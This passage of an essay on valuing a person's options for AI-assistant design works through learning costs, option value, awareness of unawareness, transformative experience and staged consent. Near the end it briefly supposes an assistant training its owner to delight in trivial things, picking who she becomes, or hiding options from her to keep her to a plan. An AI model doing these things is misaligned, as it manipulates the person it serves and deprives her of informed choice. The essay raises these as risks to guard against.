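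The trend also turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. That would fit the loop if the newer versions had learned from more recent users. But other changes around the same time could also have caused it, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. The data also cover only what people wrote to a chatbot, and someone may ask it a narrower range of questions without becoming less able to think about others.

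AI seems to have had the opposite effect in the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. After programs became stronger than the best humans, players made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had played before. These new moves also became more strongly associated with good play. The study used a program to rate moves, so imitating programs would have counted as improvement, but even imitation would have taken players beyond their own traditions.

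The two findings are compatible, because the AI systems got their ideas in different ways. Qiu and colleagues count abilities that a system acquires independently of people as one of the forces against lock-in. The strongest Go programs learned largely by playing against themselves, so they could find moves that human players had neglected for centuries. An assistant that knows only the owner's record has no independent source of ideas, but the program's manual would give it one.

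Go players also had strong reasons to look at the unfamiliar moves. The programs kept beating them, and a player who tried a new move could soon see how the game went. The owner has no such reasons to look into a calculator that always works.

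## Pricing an option that requires learning first

The shop owner's nephew could teach her the "total by group" command in ten minutes. For now, finding her sales by category takes 19 bits through the menus. Once she learned the command, it would take 5, because she could pick the whole procedure by name. A measure of her options today has to assign some number to the 5-bit version, which she doesn't have yet but could have by this evening.

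Learning an abstraction that someone else already has is usually much easier than inventing it. In 1614 John Napier complained about the tedium of long multiplications and divisions, and offered logarithms, which replace them with additions and subtractions. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by human cognition*, uses his case to argue that people look for new abstractions when their present ones make a problem too laborious. The owner, like Napier's readers, only has to learn an abstraction that someone else has already found.

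### Four ways to charge for a lesson

Suppose learning the command takes effort equivalent to 200 bits. The table shows the number of bits counted for each use of the command under four possible rules, if she will use it 10 or 100 times. The menus take 19 bits each time. These calculations are original.

| Rule | Bits per use, 10 uses | Bits per use, 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Count the option as zero until she has learned it | Not counted | Not counted |
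| Count it in full, as if she had learned it | 5 | 5 |
| Charge the selection cost plus the whole lesson | 205 | 205 |
| Spread the lesson over the expected uses | 25 | 7 |

Counting the option as zero is the easiest rule to apply, since the designer needs to know only what she can do now. But her score then doesn't depend on whether anyone or anything could teach her, so it would stay the same if her nephew moved abroad and the manual disappeared. The rule also treats an option that requires a ten-minute lesson the same as one that requires a medical degree.

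Counting the option in full protects the manual, but it treats her as already having every skill she could ever learn. She would count as able to perform heart surgery, and teaching her would not raise her score.

Counting the whole lesson at least distinguishes a short lesson from a long one, but it counts the lesson again at every use. The menus always look better at 19 bits than the command at 205, so someone who followed this method would never learn the command. Over 100 uses, the menus take 1,900 bits, whereas learning the command once and then using it takes 700.

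The comparison is right only if the effort of learning the command is spread over her later uses, which requires a forecast of how often she will use it once she knows it. Her record is a poor guide, since she may have totalled her sales by category only twice in five years because it took an afternoon each time. An observer who relied on that record would forecast too few uses, conclude that the lesson was not worth the effort and leave her with her current method.

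The spread charge of 7 bits is also an average that doesn't match any single use. With 100 uses, the first takes her 205 bits and each of the others takes 5. The average makes the totals look much easier to get this afternoon than they are, and slightly harder to get next year than they will be.

### When the lesson pays for itself

The command saves the owner 14 bits per use. She has saved 196 bits after 14 uses and 210 after 15, so it takes 15 uses to make up for the lesson.

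If later uses count for less, it takes longer. Let each use be worth γ times the one before it, starting with one straight after the lesson. The total saving over an unlimited future is

$$14+14\gamma+14\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{14}{1-\gamma}.$$

This comes to 140 bits at γ = 0.90 and 280 at γ = 0.95. It breaks even at γ = 0.93, where the total is exactly 200 bits. If γ is lower, the command never saves as many bits as the lesson takes, however often she uses it. At γ = 0.95, it does so after 25 uses instead of 15.

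One can read γ as the chance that she will still need the command next time, since she might change programs or sell the shop. The total saving depends on whether the discount applies per use or per year. At 0.95 per year, a command she uses once a year saves 280 bits in total, but one she uses every month saves about 3,280.

Aenugu states a similar test for inventing an abstraction. Let 𝓡 be a person's repertoire, *r* a possible new abstraction and *C*\*(*X*; 𝓡) the lowest cost of solving problem *X* with that repertoire. Looking for *r* is worthwhile if

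$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{discover}}(r)+C^{*}(X;\mathcal R\cup\{r\})\big]<\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{solve}}\mid X,\mathcal R\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected cost of keeping the present repertoire. If the cost of a lesson replaces the cost of discovery, the test for a single set of totals compares 205 with 19, so the owner shouldn't take the lesson. Aenugu adds that reuse can offset the cost, and expresses this as a positive average saving across future problems. A positive average is necessary but not sufficient, because the total savings must also exceed the cost of acquiring the abstraction.

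Aenugu suggests that people use tedium and frustration as signals to stop searching with the abstractions they already have. The evidence comes from episodes in the history of mathematics, not experiments, but the proposal seems plausible for someone in her third hour with a calculator. Her boredom shows that her current method takes a lot of work, but she needs her nephew to tell her whether a better one exists and how long it would take to learn.

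Some stored procedures never save as much work as they take to create. *EvoClawBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can turn their own runs into skills, which are reusable written procedures. On a subset of 12 tasks, creating and reusing skills slightly lowered the scores and raised the cost. The paper concludes that skills may be worth keeping only if agents reuse them many times. But the later runs were no cheaper than doing the task directly, and more reuse won't help if each use saves nothing. These results come from single runs of software agents, so they are weak evidence of how soon learning would save a person effort.

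### Turning ten minutes into bits

A selection cost measures how far a choice lies from a person's default, while a lesson takes time and attention, so setting the lesson at 200 bits assumes an exchange rate between the two. The lesson takes ten minutes, which makes the rate three seconds per bit. At that rate, the 14 bits saved by each use of the command equal 42 seconds, and fifteen uses save ten and a half minutes. If the owner took one second per bit, the same lesson would equal 600 bits, and it would take 43 uses to make up for it.

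One could therefore measure everything in minutes instead of bits, which would also avoid the doubtful assumption that every bit takes equally long.

The information theory does not itself provide a good measure of how hard the lesson is. One candidate is the divergence of her new default from her old one. If the procedure's probability rises from 1 in 2¹⁸ to 1 in 16 and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.8 bits, less than the information in a single fair coin flip. But this measures how much her habits changed, which has little to do with how hard it was to change them.

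The break-even point also depends on what she would do without the command. The command saves 14 bits compared with the menus, but she would probably use her calculator instead. Using the calculator takes very few bits because it is her default, but it takes an afternoon. Switching to the command would therefore save her no bits, but the first use would save at least as much time as the lesson took.

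It seems better to count the lesson's time as a loss of utility, like any other lost time, as the theory already does with the calculator's time. The designer then has to say what the owner's time is worth, which is a more familiar problem than working out how many bits a lesson contains.

### Failed lessons and shared concepts

The lesson might not work. If the owner has a 50 per cent chance of learning the command, the expected saving per use falls from 14 bits to 7, and the lesson is worth trying only if she expects at least 29 uses. With γ at 0.95, it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above about 71 per cent. Forgetting has much the same effect as a lower γ, because she may need the lesson again after any gap between uses.

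But "total by group" also gives her hours by employee and spending by month. Suppose she expects to need each of the three results five times. Five uses of one result save only 70 bits, which is not enough to justify the 200-bit lesson, but all three results together save 210. A rule that counted the full 200 bits against each option separately would reject all three, because it would count the same lesson three times.

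The effort of learning thus belongs to the abstraction, not to any single option. Similarly, accountants can divide the cost of a delivery van shared by several departments by trips, by weight or equally, and no division is the true one. The designer can decide about the lesson without dividing the effort, by adding up the savings from everything the abstraction makes available and subtracting the learning effort once. Correa and colleagues also value a set of subgoals over all the trips it serves, although they subtract nothing for learning the subgoals.

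The owner could also learn something narrower. Ho and colleagues give the example of a camper who walks to a bridge every morning. She can learn every tree and shortcut, or just head for the river and follow it. Following the river makes the walk longer but takes less time to learn, so it may suit someone with only a few days. The owner's equivalent is a note listing the six menu steps for sales by category. Suppose that learning to use the note takes 80 bits and saves 14 bits per use, the same saving as the concept. If she needs sales by category ten times and nothing else, the note leaves her 60 bits ahead, while the concept leaves her 60 behind. If she needs all three kinds of total ten times each, three such notes leave her 180 bits ahead, while the concept leaves her 220 ahead.

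Narrow lessons can also do harm in new situations. *EvoClawBench* reports that skills written after a first run can contain assumptions specific to that run, which then interfere in later ones. For example, a note telling the owner to click on the fourth column would mislead her if her next spreadsheet had its categories in the fifth.

### Making the repertoire part of the state

All four rules try to express a future lesson as a price today. The alternative is to let the model include the lesson as an event. The state of the world then has two parts, her circumstances *w* and her repertoire 𝓡, and a lesson is an action that changes 𝓡. When she pursues goal *g*, her behaviour depends on the default that she has now:

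$$\pi(a\mid w,\mathcal R,g)\;\propto\;p_0(a\mid\mathcal R)\,e^{\beta Q_g(w,\mathcal R,a)},$$

$$Q_g(w,\mathcal R,a)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(w',\mathcal R')\mid w,\mathcal R,a\big].$$

In the second line, an action's value is her chance of attaining the goal from the state the action leaves her in, discounted by γₕ for the delay. That state includes what she knows by then. The line adapts the recursion in Heitzig and Potham's measure, which already lets behaviour depend on the state.

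Suppose the owner wants her totals, and asking her nephew for a lesson is one of four equally likely things to occur to her. The other three wouldn't help her get them. The lesson works nine times in ten. Once she knows the command, it takes 5 bits to choose, so with β at 3 she gets her totals 39 per cent of the time. With γₕ at 0.99, the lesson gives her a 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.39, or about 35 per cent, chance. With that chance, she asks for the lesson about 49 per cent of the time, so her capability today is 0.49 × 0.35, or about 17 per cent. Without a lesson, her capability would be about 1 in 26,000.

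So the option has some value before she learns it, but less than it will have afterwards. The 200 bits are not part of the calculation. Before the lesson, the charge is for thinking of her nephew, and afterwards it is for picking the command. The lesson counts once, as a delay and a risk of failure. A designer who also added a learning charge to the totals would count the same ten minutes twice.

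The designer still has to decide how much the owner's later power should count now. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power, *L*, moments of low power weigh most. For one person, with the measure's parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, it becomes

$$2^{-L(w,\mathcal R)}=2^{-I(w,\mathcal R)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(w',\mathcal R')}\big],$$

where *I* is her power at the moment and γᵣ is the assistant's discount per step. Say she has three assured results now, and the totals would be an assured fourth after a lesson of *k* steps. Assume, severely, that she has zero bits of power during the lesson. (On Heitzig and Potham's own definition she would lose less, because she could still pursue her other goals afterwards.) Over a long future, not taking the lesson gives a sum of (1/3)/(1 − γᵣ). Taking it gives

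$$\frac{1-\gamma_r^{\,k}+\tfrac14\gamma_r^{\,k}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

A smaller sum means more long-term power, so the lesson is worthwhile if γᵣ*ᵏ* is above 8/9. If each step is ten minutes, the assistant should accept a lesson of up to 110 minutes when γᵣ is 0.99 and up to 19.5 hours when γᵣ is 0.999.

Another parameter, η, sets how heavily the measure penalizes uneven power over time. Raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the longest acceptable lesson at γᵣ = 0.99 from 110 minutes to 50. The designer chooses both parameters, and the owner might have a very different view of how many evenings to give up.

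This approach needs a model of how people learn, because the designer has to estimate how likely a lesson is to work for this person, how long it will take and how soon she will forget it. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper contains a cruder version. It lets β depend on the state, which gives the assistant a reason to bring about states in which people choose better. A higher β makes the owner more accurate at everything, as a good night's sleep might, but learning "total by group" makes particular options easier to choose, so the default has to change as well.

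The number of possible repertoires is also a problem. With only 20 abstractions that she might or might not have, there are over a million repertoires for each state of the world. A practical system would have to group repertoires or consider only a few lessons at a time.

Finally, someone has to decide whose time the lesson may take. If the nephew teaches the owner, the calculation should also count his evening, and a formula that adds up several people's power could include it. If the assistant teaches her, it can't spend that time helping someone else. The calculation also covers only changes in what the owner can do, but some kinds of learning change what a person values.

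### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

People can obviously learn spreadsheet commands from lessons. A study of chess suggests that they can sometimes also learn abstractions that no person has ever held. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person.

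The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the chosen line and involved as few units as possible. Each pattern was a candidate concept. Many candidates were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them out.

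To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then did better on new ones. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether the pattern could be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

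The teachability test also shows that learning from a lesson can take much less training than discovery, at least for a network. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student reached a level on those positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough to justify giving up the queen a few moves later.

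| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with those gains, ties and losses it must be at least about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is therefore less certain than reported.

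Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. All four players received the lessons, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. "Solved" meant choosing AlphaZero's move, and the study didn't test whether the players won more games. The researchers acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it. Such priming would have shifted the players' defaults without teaching them the particular concepts. A comparison group shown equally strange moves from unrelated concepts could help separate the two explanations.

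The study doesn't let us compare the effort of learning the concepts with the effort they would save later. The puzzles took the players considerable time, but nobody measured how often the concepts come up in real games or how long the players remembered them. The same examples would be useless to the shop owner, who would need years of chess first. When the repertoire is part of the state, the model can represent this by making a lesson's chance of working depend on what the learner already knows.

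Other machine concepts may be further from what people know. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers contribute more to the network's strength, so some of what makes it strong may have no close human equivalent. It may still be teachable, since grandmasters appear to have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts without any words for them, but teaching it would probably take more than a short lesson.

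## Options whose worth cannot be judged before the learning

The shop owner knows what her totals are worth to her, so she can forecast how often she would use the command and decide whether ten minutes of learning would pay off. Now suppose that she also sings in a choir and learns her part by ear from recordings. A neighbour offers to teach her to read music, which would take one evening a week for a year. She can count the evenings. But she doesn't know how much she would enjoy singing from a score or everything that reading would let her do, and a year of lessons might change what she wants from singing. (The numbers about her below are illustrative.)

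### Paying to keep a choice open

One sign that a person is unsure of her future tastes is that she will give something up to keep a choice open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who pick a menu now and choose one item from it later. He assumed, in words, that:

- The person can rank all the menus consistently.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it, so extra items never hurt.
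- If adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings none either.

Suppose next autumn the owner will join either a gospel choir, which sings by ear, or a madrigal group, which sings from scores. If she were certain to prefer gospel, holding a place in both would be worth no more to her than holding the gospel place alone. If she would rather hold both places than either one, she must think she might end up wanting either. Kreps proved that any ranking that meets his conditions has the form

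$$V(x)=\sum_{s}\max_{b\in x}U(b,s),$$

where *x* is a menu, *b* an item on it and each *s* a set of tastes the person might have later. For example:

| | If her tastes stay the same | If she comes to like written music |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel choir | 3 | 1 |
| Madrigal group | 0 | 2 |

The gospel place alone is worth 3 + 1 = 4, and the madrigal place alone is worth 2. Having both is worth 3 + 2 = 5, because she can pick the better one in each case. Keeping the madrigal place open therefore adds one unit, even though she would choose gospel if she had to decide today.

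The formula doesn't show how likely she thinks her tastes are to change. The extra place has the same value whether she has a 10 per cent chance of gaining four units from madrigals or a 40 per cent chance of gaining one. Even the list of possible tastes may be uncertain. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) describes someone who chooses between menus drawn from three items and always prefers the longer one. Her choices fit a theory in which she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two equally as well as a theory in which she is never indifferent.

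Dekel and colleagues solve this by allowing menus to include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two items. In their example, adding a coin toss to a menu is worth nothing under the first theory and half a unit under the second, so we can use her choices to tell the theories apart. They also drop the condition that extra items never make a menu worse, because a person may fear temptation or find a larger menu harder to think through.

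Kreps later applied the theory to events that a person can't foresee, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) explain in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*. The owner could write a plan for every case she can think of, such as gospel if the shop is busy and madrigals if it is quiet. If she would still pay to leave the choice open when the shop is busy, she is behaving like someone who expects her list of cases to be incomplete. The formula then gets a second sum, over possibilities that the theorist infers from her choices:

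$$V(f)=\sum_{s}\sum_{h}\max_{b\in f(s)}U(b,h,s).$$

Here *s* is a case she can list, *f*(*s*) is the menu she keeps for that case, and *h* stands for whatever else might affect her tastes. In effect, this replaces events she can't foresee with different ways she might feel about items she already knows. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether someone who actually had all those possible feelings in mind would count as having failed to foresee anything.

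This suggests a way to price the music lessons. The neighbour could ask for a small deposit to keep the offer open, and the largest deposit the owner would pay is what the option is worth to her now. She can decide on that amount without knowing how much she would enjoy reading music, as long as she knows the option exists.

People may also misjudge how their tastes will change. Ahn and Sarver study both the menus a person keeps and what the person later picks from them, and characterise when a person completely overlooks some future tastes. If many singers wouldn't pay a deposit to keep the madrigal group open but happily joined it two years later, their willingness to pay would have understated its worth.

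### Discovering a new possibility

Not having thought of an outcome is different from giving it a probability of zero. As Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, if the owner were certain that an outcome was impossible, she would bet everything she had against it. If she had never thought of it, she wouldn't think of betting against it. Telling her that it might or might not happen could then change her decision, although the statement contains no information in the usual sense.

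Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when a person discovers a new possibility, the relative likelihoods of the old ones should stay the same. This rule follows from their assumption that if two plans differ only in what happens under the old possibilities, the discovery shouldn't change which plan the person prefers.

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she would give up the lessons and a 40 per cent chance she would learn to sing her part from the page. A friend then mentions that some readers can look at a score and hear the whole piece in their heads, which had never occurred to her. The table shows two ways she could revise her beliefs.

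| Outcome of the lessons | Before | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives up | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| She can sing her part from the page | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| She can also hear the whole piece in her head | Not considered | 10% | 50% |

Both versions keep the old odds of 3 to 2, so both follow the rule, and it doesn't favour either. But the value of the lessons differs greatly between them. If giving up is worth −1, singing her part is worth 2 and hearing the whole piece is worth 10, the lessons are worth 0.2 before the discovery, and after it 1.18 in version A and 5.1 in version B.

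Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but don't consider it a weakness particular to their theory. Ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either, but one can infer them from the person's choices. One could likewise infer the new outcome's probability from the owner's choices after her friend has spoken. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the designer of a power measure, who has to set a value before the discovery. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows down the revised probabilities, but that assumption also applies to revision after the person has become aware of something new.

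In the 2013 model, the owner acts as if her list of outcomes were complete, however often she has been surprised. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) removes this limitation by adding an outcome that means "none of the above". A person's choices then reveal how likely she thinks an unknown outcome is and her "utility of the unknown", which is high if the unknown excites her and low if she fears it.

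Suppose the owner, before her friend says anything, reserves a probability of 20 per cent for outcomes she can't imagine. The two known outcomes contribute 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If she values the unknown at 5, the lessons are worth 1.16, but if she values it at −2, they are worth −0.24. Two people could therefore agree about everything they can describe and still make opposite decisions. Neither the 20 per cent nor the value of the unknown comes from any fact about reading music, and the theory doesn't determine either. A discovery also doesn't have to reduce the probability reserved for the unknown. As Karni and Vierø point out, finding the structure of DNA settled some questions but gave people reason to think they knew less than they had supposed.

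Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule about relative likelihoods isn't a general requirement of rationality, partly because it can be unclear which beliefs are old and which are new. For instance, the friend's remark might make the owner realise that reading music is a deeper skill than she had thought. She could then reasonably decide that she is more likely to give up than to reach even a basic level, which changes the old odds. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests that in difficult cases the person should first work out how the discovery changes her picture of the possibilities, and only then assign new probabilities.

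Even slight doubt about the old odds can make the rule fail. In a simplified version of Schipper's example, a person is 90 per cent confident that two outcomes are equally likely and 10 per cent confident that one is twice as likely as the other. She acts on the most probable view, so she starts with even odds. After a discovery, the even-odds view has ten possible revised versions, which share its 90 per cent equally and get 9 per cent each. The other view has only one revised version, which keeps the full 10 per cent and is now the most probable. She therefore switches to odds of 2 to 1, although she learned nothing that favoured them. This result depends on her acting on a single view instead of averaging all of them, and on how many revised versions she lists.

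Karni and Vierø also assume that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks gambles on the outcomes she already knew. Schipper reports that his 2017 experiment with Ma found no evidence against this assumption, but participants only became aware of extra lottery prizes. He thinks the assumption is less plausible when a discovery transforms the person. A year of music lessons might transform the owner, because she could come to dislike the simple arrangements she enjoys now.

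### Choosing an experience one can't imagine

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that choosing to have a child, or to remain childless, isn't rational if the choice is based on imagining what having a child would be like. Decision theory requires a value for each outcome. If that value depends on what the outcome would be like for the person, and she can learn that only by living through it, she has no value to use when she decides.

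The argument also covers smaller choices. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) discusses the example of whether to try Vegemite for the first time. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it substantially changes her core preferences or sense of who she is. Becoming a parent may be transformative in both ways.

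The main objection is that a new experience is rarely completely new. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that it usually resembles earlier ones, so a person often knows enough to judge how likely she is to find it desirable. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person can treat her own future enjoyment as one more unknown. If the owner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that reading music would be worth 4 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth −1, its expected value is 2.5. She can base those chances on what other singers tell her.

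Paul doubts that other people's reports are enough. According to *Transformative Decision* (2018), her main point is that data on large groups don't show in detail how a particular person will respond. This is true, but it also applies to a patient deciding about an operation, and we don't usually call that decision irrational. This objection to Paul seems especially strong for reading music, because the owner has already learned to read words, knows what singing is like, and can sit next to someone who reads music and watch. Paul's argument has more force for parenthood, where a person has fewer comparable experiences to draw on.

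The lessons might also change what the owner cares about. Bykvist describes this problem for a career-driven person who expects to become family-oriented after having a child, and who must decide by either her present preferences or the ones she would come to have. The owner now values an easy evening with friends, but after two years of reading music she might value accuracy and find her old choir dull. Even if she knew exactly how her values would change, she would still have to choose which ones to judge the lessons by.

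### Working towards a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people usually work towards new values over months or years, grasping them better as they go, rather than acquiring them in a single leap. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet get much from the music but believes there is more in it than she can hear. The student might promise herself a treat to stay attentive.

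Callard calls such a person's reasons *proleptic*. They include something the student can already appreciate, such as the treat, but they also stand in for a better reason she will understand only later. The student knows that her present reason is incomplete. Callard thinks this distinguishes her from an ambitious student who wants a good grade and already understands its value. The values she is trying to acquire set the standard for her progress, so her later self has a kind of authority over her present one.

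In the seventh week of lessons, the owner might practise partly because her neighbour expects it. But she might also have noticed on the page that the tenors move down whenever her own part moves up, and want to find more patterns like that. She can't yet say what reading music is worth to her, but she knows more about it than she did in the first week. She is finding this out as she learns, so a calculation made before the first lesson would use her least informed judgment.

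One objection is that a value she doesn't yet hold can't justify what she does now. If her reason comes from her later appreciation, she would seem to have had no good reason if she gave up, even though she practised just as sincerely. People can also feel that they are about to understand something important while a fraud or a sect is drawing them in. Callard can reply that a real aspirant is responding to something of real value, but this wouldn't help an assistant tell the two cases apart as they happen, because both people would describe their experience in much the same way.

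### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. For each possible life, she takes a weighted average of how much her selves in that life would value it, and then chooses by expected value as usual. Suppose the owner's past self loved singing by ear with her mother, and her selves value the two possible lives as follows:

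| Self | Life with lessons | Life without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 6 |
| Present | 3 | 5 |
| Future | 9 | 6 |

The future self is a reader in only one of the columns. If the past gets a weight of 0.1, the present 0.4 and the future 0.5, the life with lessons scores 5.9 and the life without them 5.6, so she should take the lessons. If the present gets 0.6 and the future 0.3, the scores are 4.7 and 5.4, so she shouldn't. With the past fixed at 0.1, she should take the lessons only if the future's weight is above 0.44.

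Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to choose the weights, which is reasonable in a theory of what a person may rationally do. But in a measure of options, the designer would choose the weights for everyone.

A more basic objection is that the numbers may not be comparable. Doubling all of the future self's values wouldn't change anything that self would choose, so none of her choices could show which scale was right. But with the second set of weights, doubling those values changes the scores to 7.4 with lessons and 7.2 without, which reverses the decision. Economists face the same difficulty when they add up the utilities of different people. The owner at least remembers her past values and has some idea of her future ones, which probably helps but doesn't give her a common unit.

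An option can also raise the average by creating enthusiastic selves. If an assistant could train its owner to delight in something trivial, her future delight would count in favour of the training. Giving less weight to selves who have little in common with the present one would reduce this problem, but it would also give less weight to the selves who had learned the most.

### The case for relying on her present concepts

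One could avoid all these difficulties by using only the owner's valuation today. She is the person who would give up the evenings, and the only one of these selves anyone can ask. The future reader will exist only if the owner takes the lessons, so letting that reader help decide whether she should take them uses the result of a choice as a reason for making it.

Later gratitude is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 100 singers start lessons, 40 finish and 36 of those are glad they did. If the owner asks around in the madrigal group, 90 per cent of those who finished will recommend the lessons, but only 36 per cent of those who started both finished and were glad. Some of the 36 may be glad partly because they don't want to think they wasted a year.

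Her present concepts also let her say whether she would like to find out what it is like to hear a piece from the page, even though she can't yet describe it. Paul suggests that people can rationally choose a transformative experience in order to discover what it is like. Karni and Vierø's utility of the unknown represents the same attitude as a number. A measure that relies on the owner's judgment can therefore include her curiosity without anyone having to guess what she would discover.

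Once an assistant uses values that its owner doesn't have, it is hard to see where it should stop. She might become a marathon runner, a monk or a stamp collector, and in each case be grateful to whoever changed her life. She doesn't have enough evenings for all three, and an assistant that picked one would be choosing who she becomes.

I think these arguments establish that the owner's present valuation should decide whether she takes the lessons, but not whether lessons remain available. Her lack of curiosity may be an adaptive preference, if nobody in her family ever had the chance to learn. Paul's argument applies as much to refusing an experience as to choosing it, so a decision against lessons isn't automatically well informed. Even without lessons, she will change in ways she can't foresee. Keeping the neighbour's offer open serves her whether or not she becomes curious later, and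 it doesn't require anyone to compare her present self with a future one.

### Consent before the first lesson

The owner can agree to a year of lessons without knowing exactly what they will be like. Such consent seems sufficient for music if the neighbour has told her how much work the lessons take and how many pupils give up, and if she can stop at any time. She risks wasting some evenings and perhaps losing a little of her pleasure in the old choir. The same consent would be much less convincing for a change she couldn't stop once it had begun, or one that would remove her wish to stop.

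A person who suspects that there will be options she has never heard of can't solve the problem by writing more detailed instructions. In an example from Piermont's *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (2017), Hal asks his mother to buy him a phone in six months. If he is unsure only about prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at each price. If he suspects that there will be phones he has never heard of, no set of instructions is certain to get him the best one, and he may pay to postpone the choice. Piermont proves that, in his model, only a person who knows that she is unaware of something would refuse every such set of instructions.

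It therefore seems better for the owner to consent in stages. She could agree to four lessons, then decide about the next ten with a better idea of what they involve. This also fits Callard's account, in which a person's understanding grows along with the skill. But each stage changes the person who consents to the next, so she might approve every step towards a life she would have rejected at the start. For serious changes, the owner could ask a friend to remind her of what she valued at the beginning, without giving the friend a veto.

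Staged consent works only if the teacher is honest about what else is possible. In another of Piermont's examples, Hal's mother wants to hire him to write a program. She knows of a programming language that would suit the job better than the one he plans to use, and using it would benefit them both. But she doesn't mention it, because it might make him wonder what else he is missing and turn down the job. An assistant trying to keep the owner to an agreed plan could hide options from her for the same reason.

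### Counting the option on her behalf

Someone who reads music knows about possibilities that the owner has never considered, so it would be odd to forbid that person to include them when measuring the owner's options. Heitzig and Potham's power measure allows their inclusion because it uses the owner's chance of attaining a goal, not how much she would enjoy it. If she would have a 40 per cent chance of learning to read music, that goal adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the sum at ζ = 2.

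The measure avoids Paul's problem, but it still depends on how someone lists the goals. A musician might list "sing from a score", "hear a piece from the page" and "write down a tune" as separate goals but include almost nothing the owner can already do by ear, which would exaggerate how much the lessons add. The owner should at least be able to see the list and add to it, though before the lessons she would find it hard to judge the musician's entries.

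A third party can also report what usually happens to people like her. An assistant might tell her that 36 of 100 similar singers became happy readers, and keep the lessons available for that reason. Paul's doubts about group data matter less for keeping the lessons available than for her own decision, because lessons offered to everyone need to suit only some of them. If the assistant instead used the same figure to enrol her, she would bear the consequences if she turned out to be like the other 64.
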